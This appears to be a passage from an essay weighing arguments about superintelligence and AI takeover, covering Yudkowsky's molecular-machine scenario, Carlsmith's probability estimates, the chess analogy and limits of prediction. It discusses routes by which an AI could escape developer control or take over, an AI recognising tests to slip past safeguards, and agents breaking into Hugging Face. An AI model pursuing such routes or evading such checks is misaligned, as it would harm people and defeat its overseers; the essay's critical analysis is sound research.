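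AI also still has weaknesses that matter for research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models tried real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But research judgement is improving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

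Mathematics gives the clearest sign that AI can do more than help with routine work. In November 2026 people working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This makes it hard to argue that AI cannot contribute to discoveries that have defeated the best human experts. Other results depended more on old ideas. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) described how AI-assisted searches had broken records for elliptic curves, a family of equations, with a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

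Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply. A model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much of the coding in AI research is similarly easy to check. But a new way to train the largest models may need months of expensive computing before anyone knows whether it works, so success in mathematics may not fully carry over to AI research.

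Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, expects much of AI's progress in mathematics to carry over to AI development. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

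Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. He co-wrote the 2024 study that Google DeepMind's paper called the most detailed on the returns to software research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), which Patel published two weeks after his own forecast, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Someone who accepted those figures would prepare both for an explosion within about two years and for more than a decade without one.

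## From superintelligence to specific outcomes: where support is missing

Even if AI improved itself very quickly, that alone would not show what it could do to the world. Critics complain that believers skip this question, and that once someone assumes a superintelligence, they will accept any outcome because a machine that clever "would find a way". Some people inside the rationalist community agree. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, compares the word "intelligence" to "magic", since people can use either to explain anything. By contrast, the post says, a cheetah's speed does explain why it will win a race. Speed is what a race tests, but taking over the world would depend on much more than intelligence.

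### How an "if" becomes a "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann called this kind of leap "foreshortening the conditional" in *If and Then* (2007), an essay about the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer starts with something that might become possible, then names a consequence that demands attention now, which makes the possibility look like a certainty.

One of his examples is research on ageing. It is fair to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was as bad as murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder, even though the treatment is no more likely than it was in the first version.

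Nordmann thought writers often hid the gap by confusing what the laws of nature allow with what people can build. They also extrapolated from past progress. Participants in one workshop noted that paralysed people could send a computer 40 bits a minute through brain signals, up from 2 in 2002, and that if progress continued at this rate they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that any such trend existed. In 2023 two Californian teams used brain implants to help paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop's date was too early, but its forecast was more useful than Nordmann expected.

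Nordmann also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not reason enough to take it seriously. He preferred the response to global warming, in which people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without calling for a debate on the ethics of living under water.

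Nordmann was right about the logic, but Bostrom's example has held up better than the objection to it. Anyone who began preparing for capable AI in 2007 used the time well, and a severe enough danger can justify preparation while it is still unlikely. But it is a mistake to treat every later step as settled because the first one now looks probable. Progress in AI since 2007 has made superintelligence much easier to believe in, but it has done far less to show that anyone, however intelligent, could build the molecular machines Nordmann wrote about. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog post on his essay, adds that calling for ethical debate so early can make an untested future seem inevitable.

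The same leap can affect how people choose their work. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding describes altruists who seem to move quickly from believing that AI will dominate the future to concluding that they should do technical research on fast takeoff. But AI could take a century to become dominant, or many systems could share power under laws written by people. Someone who expected either outcome might do more good by strengthening institutions. Vinding doubts that many people would defend the quick inference if asked, and is more worried about unstated assumptions.

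### Molecular machines in a few days

Yudkowsky's story of an AI that emails DNA sequences to unsuspecting laboratories is a good case for Nordmann's test. The resulting microscopic machines copy themselves, spread through the air and disable everyone within days. The foreshortened argument is that a superintelligence could design such machines, so everyone might die within a week of its arrival. The table lists what else would have to be true.

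| Subject | What has to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Existing data are enough to design a machine that copies itself outdoors | AI has designed working viruses by varying a known one, but these need living cells to copy themselves |
| Experiment | The design works after few tests or none | In a 2025 study of such viruses, about 300 designs yielded 16 that worked |
| Materials | Laboratories make the parts without asking questions, and the machines find energy and raw materials wherever they land | Companies sell DNA by post, and bacteria live on what they find, but they also run short of food |
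| Time | The machines reach people all over the world within days | Air takes weeks to circle the globe and about a year to mix between north and south |
| Human response | Nobody notices early enough to stop the AI or take shelter | A few days would leave little time to react, but months of laboratory work would leave much more |
| Afterwards | The AI can run power stations and chip factories without people | Both still need large human workforces |

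In this story, delivering the self-copying machines would be much harder than producing them. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. A machine that small and quick would need 63 doublings, or 21 hours, to produce a milligram for every person on Earth. But to reach everyone within days, the AI would have to release the machines in many places at once, which would require helpers or advance shipments. The longer those preparations took, the more chances people would have to discover them.

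Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, have argued about how such small machines would get energy. One thought that they could do little alone and would have to form colonies of some minimum size. Another answered that they could take energy from living cells, as viruses do. A third pointed out that viruses have had over a hundred million years to evolve a trick like this and have not done so. That is some evidence that it is hard, but engineers have built many things that never evolved, such as radios. Only detailed chemistry could settle the dispute, and assuming an extremely intelligent designer cannot replace it.

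Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, takes self-copying machines more seriously. He points out that something like them has transformed the planet at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. These cases show how much tiny replicators can do, but they are poor evidence for a catastrophe within days, since the oxygen took many millions of years to build up.

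The last line of the table is easy to forget because most versions of the story end with human extinction. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to maintain its computers would soon lose its electricity. AI 2027 addresses this problem by having its AIs build a robot economy before they turn on humanity.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* notes that Yudkowsky and Bostrom both offered their takeover stories as hypothetical examples. Yudkowsky never claimed that an AI would have to use molecular machines. A critic who refutes one of these stories has therefore ruled out one route to disaster, but still has to consider how many others there might be.

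### Multiplying steps and counting routes

If a story has six steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. A reader might find every step convincing and still be wrong to expect the ending. At 90 per cent a step, the chance would be about 53 per cent, so fairly small differences in confidence about each step greatly change the result.

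Suppose there are five independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to it. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one does. So someone could be wrong about every detail of the route they consider most likely and still have good reason to worry about the disaster.

This second calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all five first require the AI to escape its developers' control, which has a 20 per cent chance, and each route then works half the time, each still has a 10 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 19 per cent. Most takeover stories share such requirements. The AI must have harmful goals, it must be capable enough to act on them, and people must fail to stop it. A tenth or twentieth route therefore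 adds less to the overall chance than it seems to.

Karnofsky had objected in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's scenario required too many things to be true at once. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to assign probabilities to such a series of claims. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in April 2021, deals with AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or hacking. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

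| What happens by 2070 | Chance, given the lines above |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
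| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 per cent. He called these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He also said he suspected that visions of the future this specific tend to be wrong, and that the people he discussed it with were mostly friends and colleagues who were already worried.

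Carlsmith's report is a good answer to the charge that people who assume superintelligence will then accept any claim about what it could do. In his fifth premise, he sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human power. He gives humanity a 60 per cent chance of stopping short of the latter, rather than assuming that the AI would find a way. His argument also requires neither molecular machines nor a sudden takeoff. Its weakness is that the remaining 40 per cent is a judgement unsupported by any record of similar cases, yet it affects his final estimate as much as a measured figure would.

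Yudkowsky thinks the method itself is misleading, and calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each stage, or about 2 per cent overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

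Yudkowsky thought people tend to make three mistakes with such lists. They forget that if the early stages have happened, the world is probably different from what they thought, so they should be much more confident about the later ones. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. And they avoid very high probabilities because these sound overconfident, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

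Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate the chance that people frozen after death will ever be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already took the earlier stages into account, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another reader recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament had used it all the time. Yudkowsky had found three real ways to misuse a list of stages, but someone who avoids them is applying the rules of probability correctly.

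Carlsmith knew about the problem and recast his argument with three premises instead of six. He still got about 5 per cent, though he said he had grown used to the original numbers. In May 2023 a group of superforecasters judged the same six premises. They gave the first three higher probabilities than Carlsmith had, and the other three much lower ones. Multiplying the group's figures gives 0.2 per cent, yet its overall estimate was 1 per cent. The two need not match, because each member may combine high and low answers differently, but a fivefold gap is a good reason to distrust any precise result.

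The choice of which outcome to break into stages matters even more. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by Eli Lifland, who later worked on AI 2027, criticises Carlsmith for framing the problem as avoiding a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took six achievements at 70 per cent each, the same multiplication that made catastrophe look unlikely would put the chance of lasting safety at 12 per cent. Listing many routes to disaster can overstate the risk because, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out, slightly overestimating each route can greatly inflate the total. Five independent routes at 10 per cent each make 41 per cent, but if the true figure for each is 3 per cent, the total is 14 per cent.

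### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The main defence of the story is that nobody should expect to know how a superintelligence would win. Yudkowsky explained this with chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak player cannot predict Garry Kasparov's next move, and would guess the same move for him as for an ordinary grandmaster, but can still predict that Kasparov will beat the grandmaster. Believing that someone is very good at chess means expecting them to win, even without knowing which moves they will make.

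Yudkowsky and Soares now use Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, as their example. On their book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* applies the example to AI in general. It argues that as an AI gets better at steering events, its actions become harder to predict but its success becomes easier to predict. Anyone who could describe exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity would have to be about as good at strategy as it was. The lack of such a description is therefore to be expected, whether or not the danger is real.

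This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks they are safe because nobody has named the winning move, and it holds even if the machine is imperfect. A discussion of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* mentions artificial chess puzzles, hundreds of moves long, that people can solve and computers cannot, yet Stockfish still beats everyone. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters work together on one move a day against AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained in under 24 hours. Its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, but insists that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

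The comparison is weaker in other ways. People trust Kasparov and Stockfish to win because each has an enormous record of games against strong opponents, and there is no such record for superintelligences against civilisations. AlphaZero could also practise against itself millions of times, because a computer can apply the rules of chess exactly. No computer can simulate a government or a human body that accurately, so an AI would have to learn some of what it needed slowly, from the world itself.

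A prediction about Kasparov also depends on knowing what he wants. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* observed that someone who knew how likely Kasparov was to make each move would still need to know that he was trying to win. Chess players always know this about each other, so the chess argument cannot show whether a powerful AI would work against humanity at all, which is the main question in alignment.

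The starting position matters too. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight, so great skill can make up for a real disadvantage. But no program can win with only a king, however well it plays, and a perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful child. An AI would start with access to some computers and perhaps some money, while people would start with the power stations, factories and armies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that an AI can improve its own position, but not how far it could go against people trying to stop it. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists this among the questions they leave open.

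Others compare people facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees facing people. Vinding argues that the comparison misleads because humans have language and science and chimpanzees have neither. The step from knowing no physics to knowing a good deal of it can happen only once, and people can understand in general terms what a cleverer mind might do. A superintelligence is therefore less likely to be wholly incomprehensible. This offers little protection, because people can understand how they were harmed without having been able to prevent it.

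Even if the chess analogy held completely, it would support only the claim that the AI would reach its goal. Someone who cannot predict the moves has no grounds for expecting molecular machines, a death toll of eight billion, or a four-day war. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this when they say they can predict the ending but not the route. A campaigner who uses the analogy to defend a detailed story is relying on an argument that assumes nobody can know the details.

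### The limits of prediction

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson made a different objection in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), which was that people who expect almost unlimited power from a superintelligence often assume the world is predictable enough for it to exploit. Many systems are chaotic, which means that small uncertainties about them grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten they are less accurate than the average for the time of year. Better measurement helps little. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days. Nobody can remove the error altogether, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure an atom.

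Heninger and Johnson suspected that human brains are partly chaotic too. If so, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict what a person would do in some situations, and would find it harder to manipulate anyone precisely for long. They conceded that a superintelligence could often predict averages even when it could not predict individual events, might find patterns that people have missed, and could far outperform people at many other tasks.

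Readers replied that steering a system requires much less than predicting it. People cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes, a skilled pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers, and a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting anything. One reader argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer because a tiny push can have a huge effect, but nobody can know which push to give without knowing the system's exact state. Others pointed out that an AI would have to keep watching and correcting, and that people correcting in the opposite direction could undo its work. One suggested that a person whom an AI was manipulating might recover by spending time away from it in the countryside.

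Chaos is therefore a strong argument against a plan that must run for months without adjustment, such as publishing one article and relying on it to bring down a government a year later. It is a much weaker argument against an AI that stays connected and changes its plan as it goes. Chaos also makes communication important, because an AI that loses contact with events can no longer correct them.

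### Details that nobody wants to publish

Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed and plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone, but Nielsen gives three reasons why they are unlikely to get one. Anyone who worked out such an account would hesitate to publish it, in case somebody used it. A method that people can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find, so it is a poor example of what a superintelligence might discover. And a convincing account would probably make people act, preventing the disaster it described.

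Nielsen does not think this excuses believers from giving reasons. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could say which materials might work and how the reaction would run away. But they had the advantage of warning about a weapon people could already understand. Still, the bomb sounded absurd to anyone who did not know the new physics. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted it would never go off.

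Leahy's mistake is a good reason not to dismiss a danger because it sounds impossible, but other frightening ideas have turned out to be wrong. Before the first nuclear test, some of the bomb's physicists wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere, and they calculated that it could not. The dilemma explains why evidence for a detailed takeover story is missing, but it does not replace that evidence. If believers treated every missing detail as a sign of prudence, missing details could never count against their story.

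Experts can solve part of the problem by examining dangerous plans in private, much as Szilard and Einstein wrote to the president rather than to a newspaper. Governments and companies already do this when they test whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the experts. Private review can't cover methods that nobody has thought of, but researchers can test the abilities that such methods would need, for example by measuring how often an AI's harmless protein designs work at the first attempt. If the rate rose from 5 per cent to 95, the molecular-machine story would become more plausible without anyone having to publish a recipe.

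Nielsen suspects that much of the disagreement comes from people's professional training. Physicists and chemists have a strong sense of how much undiscovered power matter may contain, while economists notice scarcity and delay. He thinks superintelligence would greatly speed up science, though some facts would still take a long time to observe. He also thinks people will probably one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to do catastrophic damage to humanity, and that superintelligence would make this happen much sooner. He does not argue for this second belief in detail, because he says that would mean conveying an entire culture. This is a good reason for funders to consult people from more than one field.

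### What scholars leave out

The missing support might be in academic journals. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 results. After removing duplicates, they read 188 abstracts, kept 110 papers for closer study and then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria.

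Bareis and colleagues found many dates and probabilities in the papers but very little about what an AI would need to become dangerous. Almost none of the papers discussed chips, electricity, money, ownership or politics. Thorstad's paper on the limits to growth was one of the few exceptions. Some authors assumed that machines would eventually become conscious without explaining how. Others moved from existing AI to hypothetical AI without clearly describing the latter. Bareis and colleagues think that precise numbers give such papers an authority they have not earned.

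This is good evidence that peer review has not made authors fill in the missing steps. It is weaker evidence about the best arguments for the danger, because believers have published most of those arguments in books, blog posts and reports, which the review left out. The omissions include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases do not contain every view, and that critics also seem to publish elsewhere. Their evidence cannot establish their claim that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones, because a badly argued paper barely changes the probability of its conclusion.

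Some researchers have tried to avoid the weaknesses of sudden-takeover scenarios by describing a slow one. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that add up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing influence as AI replaces them at work, in culture and in government. Neither scenario requires a secret weapon or a single all-powerful machine.

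Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that even these scenarios leave out an important factor, human resistance. In his view, they include many processes that increase the danger and none that slow it down, so society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Yet English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects the interests of people who depend on AI companies to clash with those of people who have lost their jobs to AI. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect powerful AI. This break could happen before such AI exists.

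Jedlička is right that a scenario with no opposition is incomplete, but opposition would not necessarily make the outcome safer. By his own account, the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, and expect governments to use AI to suppress it. Fear of powerful AI might lead governments to agree on limits, but it might also lead them to race each other or start a war. Conflict widens the range of possible futures and makes any single forecast less reliable, including Jedlička's own of two hostile camps.

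### Cures, abundance and safety

Predictions of utopia skip many of the same steps. Some predict that molecular machines like those that kill everyone in Yudkowsky's example will instead make everyone rich. Nordmann quotes the argument that if such manufacturing were possible within 20 to 50 years, people would have to prepare for an age of global abundance. Someone would still have to invent the machines, supply them with energy and materials, and decide who owned them, and each of these steps is as uncertain here as in predictions of catastrophe.

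A cure for ageing is a simpler case. A superintelligence might propose a treatment in an afternoon, but confirming directly that it adds 30 years to people's lives would take decades. Researchers could save time by measuring signs of ageing in the blood if they had good evidence that those signs predicted lifespan, but getting that evidence would also require long studies. Anyone who promises a cure within a few years of superintelligence should explain how the AI would avoid these delays.

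Believers in a glorious future have often treated how it would come about as a minor matter. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Vinge wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict the process that would lead to the singularity, but that this was "not important". Kurzweil called the Singularity humanity's destiny and expected intelligence to spread until it filled the universe. Long before either, the American historian Henry Adams studied the growth of coal production and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that people who consider such a transformation inevitable bear a heavy burden of proof, whether they welcome or dread it.

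Confident predictions of safety deserve the same scrutiny. The prediction that somebody would just switch off a misbehaving AI depends on that person noticing the problem, persuading whoever was in charge, finding every copy, and finishing before the AI did serious harm. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, given the ones before, the plan would work about two-thirds of the time. Five independent safeguards that each catch half of all failures would together catch 97 per cent. But the safeguards may not be independent, because an AI that had learned to recognise when people were testing it might get past several of them at once.

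In a paper included in the review by Bareis and colleagues, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini suggest that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. Such agents have the advantage that people can give them goals in plain language and read some of their reasoning. But an estimate that low requires great confidence in the argument behind it. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 10 per cent, that possibility alone adds 0.1 percentage points, twice the original estimate.
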